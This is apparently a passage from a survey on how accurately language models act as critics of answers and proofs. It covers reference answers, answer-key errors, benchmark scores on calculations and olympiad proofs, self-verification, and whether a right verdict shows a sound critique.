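Luo and colleagues told the critic models that they would not have the correct answer. Many other tests provide it, which changes the task from finding a flaw to comparing two answers. Yan and colleagues measured the difference on the balanced version of their test, where Qwen3-32B scored 95.80% with the reference answer and 78.90% without it.

A reference helps most when a question has only one right answer. In an experiment from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of short factual answers had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% with the reference and 64.5% with no supporting information. When the judge checked article summaries, a reference summary did not help. The judge scored 55.2% with it, 56.5% with nothing, and 76.9% with the article. Many summaries of an article can be accurate, and the reference led the judge to fault correct sentences.

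Critics don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked critics to grade answers against them. The critics often relied on what they already knew instead, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem. A critic's high score on a test that supplies references may therefore partly reflect its own knowledge of the answers.

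### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, a critic loses points for judging correctly. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 GSM8K test problems, checked those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. An error rate of about 2% matters little when scoring a weak critic, but it is larger than any of the gains from self-check. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), many of the faulty GSM8K keys treat percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount per period. Automatic grading adds other errors, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key has "4".

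The way Luo and colleagues selected questions probably makes wrong answer keys less common and ambiguous questions more common. If the key is wrong, a good generator will rarely give the supposedly correct answer, so the correctness rate will be low and the question will tend to drop out. If the question is ambiguous, the attempts may split between two reasonable readings, giving a correctness rate near 1, which the selection favors. The "convincing wrong answer" may then be a correct answer to the other reading.

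Incomplete answer keys mostly make grading too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 open-ended answers against references wrongly failed 66 good answers and passed 5 bad ones. A critic tested against those labels would appear to accept too many wrong answers.

Errors also spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, according to a check that used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models. Some of the errors came from GSM8K and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, including ones for testing judges.

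Correcting a benchmark's labels can reveal model failures that the label errors had hidden. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove mistakes and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary math problems, and errors in the answer key could no longer explain those failures.

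## How accurately current models judge answers

As of late 2026, the best models make very few mistakes when they check routine calculations, but they still misjudge many mathematical proofs. Their balanced accuracy is above 97% on medical physics calculations and roughly 80–88% on olympiad proofs. On a set of university-level proofs chosen to be hard to judge, the best score is 76%. These figures measure only whether the models' verdicts are correct.

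### Calculations with planted errors

Hospital physicists calculate radiation doses and routinely check one another's work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests 12 models on both tasks. A program generates a case, computes the right answer and writes a worksheet as if from a colleague. Half of the worksheets contain one planted error, and the rest are correct. The model checking the work never sees the right answer. It sees the whole worksheet in one version of the test and only the colleague's final result in the other.

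The table shows ten of the models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Own calculations correct | Wrong worksheets rejected | Correct worksheets rejected | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 4 |
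| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5 | 90 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0 | 95 | 42 | 92 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7 | 83 | 5 | 97 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8 | 96 | 67 | 90 | 85 |

(Most of Claude Fable 5.1's failed calculations were replies that broke off or that its provider blocked. It got 98.5% of the completed ones right.)

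Most of the planted errors were large, changing the final result by at least 5% in 85% of the wrong worksheets. A rule that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range caught 37% of the errors and rejected 5% of the correct results.

Smaller errors were harder to catch. Nusrat ran a separate test on 20 worksheets that left out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient, a mistake that changes the result by only 3.0–6.5%. The three best models in this test caught the mistake in every worksheet, but three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20.

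Weaker models rejected more correct answers when they saw only the result. They had to redo the calculation, and they apparently rejected the colleague's correct number because it differed from their own wrong one. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b together rejected 71 correct results and proposed a wrong replacement each time.

When errors are rare, even a low rate of false rejections can mean that most rejections are wrong. Nusrat estimated how often a rejection would be correct if 1% of the calculations being checked were wrong and the critic saw only results. For the seven weaker models, at most 9% of rejections would be correct. For the five strongest, the estimates range from 20% to 100%, because a few false rejections in the test change them greatly.

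### Olympiad proofs

Proofs are harder to judge because the critic has no number to recompute. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on Hard2Verify, from Pandit and colleagues, and IMO-GradingBench, two collections of model-written olympiad solutions with human labels. In IMO-GradingBench, a proof counts as correct only if it earned full marks. The table shows the models' balanced accuracy.

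| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

The scores are close together, and Claude Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on one of the two sets.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones. Each model judged proofs from three olympiad collections, using three prompts and three runs per prompt. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting.

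Almost all of the gap between large and small models came from false acceptances. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while their rates of false rejection differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a "false negative", since for them a "positive" is a proof that the critic rejects.)

Prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model. All three prompts required an explanation and a verdict of correct or incorrect, but one gave few instructions, one used a point scale, and one required a strict step-by-step check. With the strict prompt, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy as a result. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may miss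 how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap. A difference of a few points between critics in separate papers may therefore be due only to different prompts.

Verdicts also changed from run to run. Naik and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same verdict on a proof in all three runs. The small models did this up to 25 percentage points less often than the large ones, and all the models became more consistent with more reasoning. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

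#### Repairing a flawed proof without reporting the flaw

Naik and colleagues found two common patterns when they read the false acceptances. Sometimes the critic repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and declared it valid. In one case, gpt-oss-120b accepted an invalid way of combining inequalities without checking it.

In other cases, the critic supplied an argument that the proof lacked, then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. In a hypothetical example, a proof about all whole numbers deals only with even ones. A critic that knows enough mathematics to find this flaw may instead work out the odd case itself, conclude that the theorem is true, and accept the incomplete proof.

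One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues developed uses this habit by asking the critic to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair required any real change. Across 12 prompts, including this one, gpt-oss-120b found all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had identified those errors beforehand with the help of correct proofs and grading guides, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. With the best single prompt, gpt-oss-120b found only 108 errors, though it could recognize most of the ones it missed when given other prompts.

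Rejecting a proof whenever the model finds fault with it under any of the 12 prompts would reject too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore searched for a second set of 12 calls to the model, and accepted a proof if the model accepted it in at least 8 of them. On one collection, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

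*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar result for cheap open models. The best of them matched leading models on pass/fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every verdict was a pass made acceptances more reliable, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

#### How well people agree

Human graders are a useful comparison because they don't fully agree with each other either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by inserting errors into correct ones. Two people graded each solution from 0 to 7. Their grades matched 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

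The two human graders' agreement with each other was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and larger differences are penalized more heavily. None of the 20 models agreed with the human grades that well. But assigning partial credit is harder than judging whether a proof is correct, since a grader can correctly reject a proof and still give it 5 points instead of 2.

### Advanced proofs in VerifierBench

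Kong and colleagues built VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests critics, from 888 model-written proofs. The problems came from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. To find proofs that were hard to judge, the researchers had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each one several times and kept only plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied.

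Experts with PhD-level training then read each proof to the end, listed the recoverable errors, located the first fatal error, if any, and suggested corrections. Many earlier datasets mark only the first error, but in model-written proofs a trivial error often comes before the one that matters.

The table shows verdict scores for nine of the critics, averaged over four attempts at each proof. Balanced accuracy can be calculated from the two columns before it. "Xhigh" is GPT-5.5's highest setting for reasoning effort.

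| Critic | Accuracy on valid proofs | Accuracy on invalid proofs | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 64.4% |
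| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 65.9% |

The researchers removed proofs that were easy to judge, so these critics would probably do better on ordinary proofs. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

GPT-5.5 rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepts almost all of them but also accepts 62% of the invalid ones. If half of the proofs in a collection were valid, 75% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. But 91% of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 rejected would be invalid, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore be better for selecting valid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 might be better for someone who wants to act only on reliable rejections.

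#### Strictness and missed errors

Kong and colleagues examined the mistakes of two critics. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, and 94 of these rejections were too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent ways of stating something and unimportant choices of notation as serious errors. Some of these objections might count as correct under the stricter standard of Hard2Verify. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112.

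Despite this difference in strictness, the two critics missed similar kinds of errors:

| Main error in the invalid proofs accepted | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or circular argument | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| Structure, such as an incomplete argument | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Strategy, such as proving the wrong thing | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Assumptions, such as misapplying a theorem | 0.9% | 2.0% |
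| Other | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Kong and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, where only 27.7% of failures were reasoning errors and 2.1% were structural. They conclude that a model can be good at avoiding a type of error and still overlook it in someone else's proof. The comparison gives some support to this conclusion, but the shares also depend on which errors the proofs contained. If most of the invalid proofs had faulty reasoning, most of the missed errors would be reasoning errors even if the critic caught every type equally well.

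Critics can also lean towards rejection. *VerifierBench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tests how well models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 19 models. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3% accuracy) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). A program written in advance may reject a valid solution because it is unusual, whereas a critic reading a proof can follow an unfamiliar approach.

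### Small models on easier tasks

Small models can score well as judges when the task is easier and they are given the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The models judged answers to school mathematics, science and common-sense questions, and they saw the reference answer each time. Each model made 64,824 judgments per setting.

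The best critic, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), had a verdict accuracy of 89.55%, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) reached 88.22%. The best models scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description.

Instructions also affected their accuracy much less than in the experiments of Naik and colleagues. Laddha and colleagues told the best critics to adopt six roles, including a strict judge and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. Strictness makes little difference when the critic only has to compare two answers.

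These scores look less impressive given how often the generators were right. On the school math set GSM8K, the two generators answered 95.45% and 82.49% of the questions correctly, so a critic that accepted every answer would have scored about 89%.

### Whether judging is easier than solving

Some answers are easier to check than to find. A sudoku solution takes a minute to check and much longer to work out. Flaws in a proof can be harder to spot, because the critic may need to understand the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

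Kong and colleagues compared how well models prove theorems with how well they judge proofs, using the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Each model tried to prove the theorems and judged 91 proofs of them, written by other systems and, in some cases, possibly by itself. They then ranked 11 model configurations on both tasks and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For the judging scores in this comparison, models also had to give a sound rationale for the verdict.

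| Judging score | Correlation with solving |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on invalid proofs | 0.784 |
| Accuracy on valid proofs | −0.492 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Models that were better at writing proofs were much better at rejecting invalid ones. They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so their overall scores for judging proofs were hardly any better. GPT-5.5-xhigh proved 62.1% of the theorems and had a balanced F1 of 58.0, while GLM-5.2 proved only 36.0% and had the highest balanced F1, 68.1.

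With so few models, correlations of 0.214 and −0.492 could easily arise by chance, but 0.784 is unlikely to. The solving scores are also imperfect, because an automatic critic graded the proofs. Skill at solving probably helps a model find errors. It is less certain that it also makes a model too strict, since this may depend on how developers trained a few particular models.

A model can judge proofs better than chance even when it can rarely write them itself. gpt-oss-120b proved only 5.7% of the theorems it was given, but when judging proofs of the same theorems, it accepted 95.9% of the valid ones and rejected 32.5% of the invalid ones for a sound reason.

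Models that can do a calculation may also misjudge someone else's. In Nusrat's test, Mistral Large 3 solved 84.8% of the calculations but rejected 67% of the correct worksheets, though the comparison is not exact because the worksheets covered only five of the calculations' ten subjects. In the separate test of the missing distance correction, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 results that left it out. GPT-6 Luna applied it in 17 of its own 20 calculations but was one of the models that accepted most of the faulty worksheets.

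Training a model on one ability, solving problems or judging solutions, doesn't reliably improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. Half the solutions in each batch to be judged were correct, so a copy could not earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict.

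In the smallest model, training to solve problems did not improve its ability to judge its own solutions. The researchers also tested all three sizes on solutions by a different model, with these verdict accuracies:

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
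| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems improved the largest model's verdicts almost as much as learning to judge answers did, so the two abilities may be less separate in larger models.

Learning to judge also taught the models to solve problems. Across six mathematics tests, the copies trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The largest judging copy used about a quarter as much text. Learning to judge may teach solving because judging a solution without a reference answer often requires solving the problem again.

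### Judging one's own answers

Early work on self-critique was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models' accuracy often fell when they reviewed and revised their answers without outside feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph coloring and planning. GPT-4 did worse when it critiqued its own solutions, but considerably better when a reliable checking program judged them instead.

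A fairly accurate critic can still lower a model's accuracy by rejecting correct answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, then rejects 10% of its correct answers and replaces them with incorrect ones. It loses nine correct answers, so it would have to fix nine of its ten original wrong answers to get back to 90.

It's also not obvious how a model could find flaws in its own answer, since it should have avoided any it was aware of. One explanation is that a model writes an answer a piece at a time and cannot see the whole until it has finished. Its choice of words is also partly random, so it may write something that it would reject on reflection. A second look can catch such slips, but it is less likely to catch a false belief like those behind many wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

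There is some direct evidence that models have information about their errors that doesn't show in their answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used signals inside Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether the model would catch its own mistakes. This prediction scored 0.917, compared with 0.646 for one based on the probability the model gave its answer and the confidence it stated.

Whether asking a model to check its own answer is worth the extra computation depends on the alternative. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that this self-check was sometimes much better at identifying wrong answers than the average probability of the words in the answer. Its advantage was considerably smaller over the total probability of the answer, which doesn't require running the model a second time. In other settings, the self-check's results varied between models and,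 for some models, with the wording of the prompt.

#### Leniency towards one's own answers

Language models often accept their own wrong answers when asked to judge them, but the reason is disputed. A model might be biased toward its own answers, or the mistakes it makes might be the ones that are hardest for it to detect.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* supports the explanation based on difficulty. A model that strongly tended to accept its own answers did not show this tendency with wrong answers it had not written. It changed its answer for 75% of the most plausible ones, 93% of the less plausible ones and 99% of the unrelated ones. The researchers concluded that the model has no fixed tendency to agree and readily rejects clearly wrong answers.

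*Verification Mirage* found evidence of both causes in questions about medical images. Critics sometimes favored their own answers over other models' answers even when both were correct, which suggests a general preference for their own work. But on average they favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, so a general preference can't be the whole explanation.

A model that judges leniently isn't necessarily reluctant to change its work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would accept a correction to their own draft less often than a model that had not written the draft, using corrections that a program had confirmed to be right. It found little or no such effect. However, the experiment didn't test the hardest part of self-critique, which is finding the error, because the models were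 given the correction.

### Errors in research papers and in FrontierMath

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 published psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, because different systems tended to find different errors. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure how many sound passages the systems also criticized.

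A larger case involves FrontierMath, an AI benchmark of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The research institute Epoch AI runs the benchmark. In a notice dated May 11, 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

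The corrected version followed on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The AI-assisted review therefore found serious problems that the original vetting had missed. But these figures aren't enough to calculate the critic's accuracy. A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag in the May notice was valid, the notice covered only about 117 of the 147 problems that Epoch AI later changed or removed. The rest may have contained less serious errors, or the review may have found them after the notice. The figures also don't include the number of flags that the human reviewers dismissed.

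A smaller project published more of these details. *BENCHMARKS IN LEIPZIG* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. An AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After discussions with the contributors, the organizers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. The review still missed some wrong answers, and contributors corrected four more in the key after models attempted the questions. Three of the four were changed to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

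## The argument that a right verdict shows a good critique

Luo and colleagues give one sentence of justification for scoring only the verdict. Earlier studies had found a strong correlation between the accuracy of a chain of thought and the accuracy of the final answer, so they use the accuracy of the verdict as a proxy for the quality of the analysis. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

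1. When models solve problems, right final answers mostly come from right chains of thought.
2. Judging an answer after writing a critique is a task of the same kind.
3. The critique produces the verdict.

Therefore, verdict accuracy can stand in for critique quality.

Luo and colleagues state only the claim about problem solving, for which they cite three studies. The argument needs the other two premises as well. The cited studies looked at solutions to problems, so their results apply to critiques only if judging works the same way. And if a model settles on its verdict by some other route and then writes a critique to match, a right verdict is no evidence that the critique is good. (Experiments that remove or alter a model's written reasoning bear on this last point.)

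### The three cited studies

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports a manual check of 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem. According to the main text, the reasoning was correct in all but two, which reached the answer by coincidence. An appendix gives the number of coincidences as one and includes the example. In that problem, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. The model calculated that 12 penguins swam and 12 ate, then gave 12 as the number still sunbathing, without subtracting the two groups from 36.

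Two in 50 is 4%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also graded leniently. One problem asks how many pieces of pie the guests at a lunch took if 14 of 40 are left. The model wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces and that 26 were left. The 26 matched the answer key, and the researchers treated the mix-up as a minor imperfection. The 50 problems were also easy for LaMDA, which solved only 14.3% of GSM8K.

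The same researchers read 50 chains of thought that led to wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was correct except for a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step. A correct answer from LaMDA was therefore good evidence of correct reasoning, while a wrong answer was weaker evidence of seriously bad reasoning.

The second citation, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), introduced Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues randomly chose 100 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They read the solutions by a 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva and counted false positives, which are correct final answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The table shows false positives as a share of correct answers.

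| Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

Lewkowycz and colleagues call the overall rate low but note that the rate increases with difficulty. The overall rate is an average that gives more weight to levels where Minerva was right more often. It would be 11–13% if every level counted equally. A model that solved more of the hard problems could therefore have a higher overall rate, even with the same rate at every level.

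They also looked at problems where the most common of Minerva's 256 answers was wrong and only one attempt matched the answer key. They estimated that 30% of these matches were false positives.

The third citation, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), adds no evidence. It compared models on six benchmarks and scored only final answers, on the grounds that correct steps and correct final answers are "strongly correlated". For this it cited the same two studies, so the evidence for the correlation still consists of two hand checks, one of 50 solutions and one of 100. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* also applied the claim to benchmarks with multiple-choice questions, where a model can more easily be right by luck.

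### Faulty working on harder problems

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later checked many more solutions to build *ProcessBench*, a test of whether critics can locate errors. They collected solutions by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families and had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the earliest wrong step. The table covers only the solutions with a correct final answer.

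| Source of the problems | Solutions with a correct final answer | Of these, solutions with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (harder olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, but the exact figures depend on the method. The experts could count a missing justification as an error, though a more lenient reader might not. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed on them, and discarding them could have raised or lowered the shares.

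In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer, but still found false positives across the Llama and Qwen models and the three problem sets they tested. Generating many solutions and selecting the best one did not make false positives much rarer.

The strongest models of 2025 also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found faulty reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound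 reasoning.

### What counts as faulty reasoning

Two studies from 2026 used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Their figures differ widely, mainly because they counted different things.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge to count solutions that reach the correct answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. The shortcut rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Depending on the model, shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers. The judge found only 61% of the shortcuts in a set of 300 expert-labeled solutions, so Ren and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

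But some of these shortcuts are sound reasoning. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. A matching product still proves the answer correct, because a number has only one factorization into primes.

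Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for false statements instead. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless:

- Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired.
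- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that made no difference to the conclusion.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

Only 1.3% of the correct answers therefore came from a faulty argument. In one of the two cases, the question asked in part whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a series are below 14, and it got the count right despite calculating some of the values wrongly. Both questions had a small range of possible answers, which makes it more likely that a model is right by chance.

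The 16% figure is too high to apply to critiques, because a critique with a harmless slip in a side remark is still sound. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count plausible but unsupported claims as errors, and a critique that offers only a suspicion is unsound. On easy problems, the evidence supports the claim that right answers mostly come from right reasoning, but on hard problems it does so only if harmless errors and valid shortcuts don't count as wrong reasoning.

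### The chance of being right by accident

The argument's largest weakness is its assumption that judging resembles solving. The researchers who checked LaMDA's reasoning suggested that it was mostly correct because the right answer to an open question is hard to reach by coincidence. In the same appendix, they warned that wrong reasoning was much more likely to lead to right answers on multiple-choice questions and questions with two possible answers. A verdict has only two possible answers, "correct" or "incorrect", so their explanation doesn't apply to it.

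Later evidence supports the warning. *GeoLaux* (2025), a benchmark of long geometry problems, found that correct answers with faulty working were far more common in multiple-choice problems than in problems with open answers. They were also far more common in proofs, where the problem already states the conclusion the model has to reach.

A simple model shows how much the number of possible answers matters. Let *q* be the share of critiques that are sound, and assume that a sound critique always ends in the right verdict. Let *g* be the chance that an unsound critique ends in the right verdict anyway. Then:

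- Verdict accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *g*
- Share of right verdicts that rest on sound critiques = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *g*)

The same formulas apply to problem solving if *q* is the share of sound solutions. The value of *g* might be 0.01 for an open numerical answer, compared with 0.5 for a guess between two verdicts.

| Sound reasoning (*q*) | Accuracy, open answer | Right answers that rest on sound reasoning | Accuracy, two-way verdict | Right verdicts that rest on sound critiques |
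|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 96% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 60.4% | 99% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

With open answers, nearly all correct answers come from sound reasoning, even if the model usually reasons badly. LaMDA, for example, solved 14.3% of GSM8K. If 96% of those solutions were sound, *q* was about 0.14 and *g* about 0.007. A critic that gave sound critiques just as rarely, and otherwise guessed between two verdicts, would be right 57% of the time, but only 24% of its right verdicts would rest on sound critiques.

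The formula can also be turned around to estimate *q* from verdict accuracy:

- *q* = (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

When *g* is 0.5, *q* is twice the accuracy minus one. The largest PaLM-2 had an accuracy of 54.14% on code, which gives a *q* of about 0.08, so only about 15% of its right verdicts would rest on sound critiques. The test had 1,082 programs, so chance alone could make the estimate of *q* anything from about 0.02 to 0.14. More recently, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 76.1% on the difficult proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, which gives a *q* of about 0.52.

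Some direct measurements also suggest that critics often give right verdicts without good reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The eight critics that Yeadon and colleagues tested rejected 62% of the faulty physics solutions on average, but identified the first false step in only 26%. The 26% figure is a strict measure of soundness, because either of two neighboring steps could often be defended as the first false one.

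### Where the guessing model fails

The estimate of *q* is very sensitive to the assumption that *g* is 0.5. At an accuracy of 54.14%, *q* would be 0.24 if *g* were 0.4, and almost zero if *g* were 0.54.

Unsound critiques can reach the right verdict more or less often than a coin flip would. If a wrong answer repeats a popular misconception that the critic shares, the critic will tend to accept it. Luo and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers for their test, which probably lowers *g*. But a critic might correctly judge that a price is too high without identifying why, or find the right line and misdescribe the mistake.

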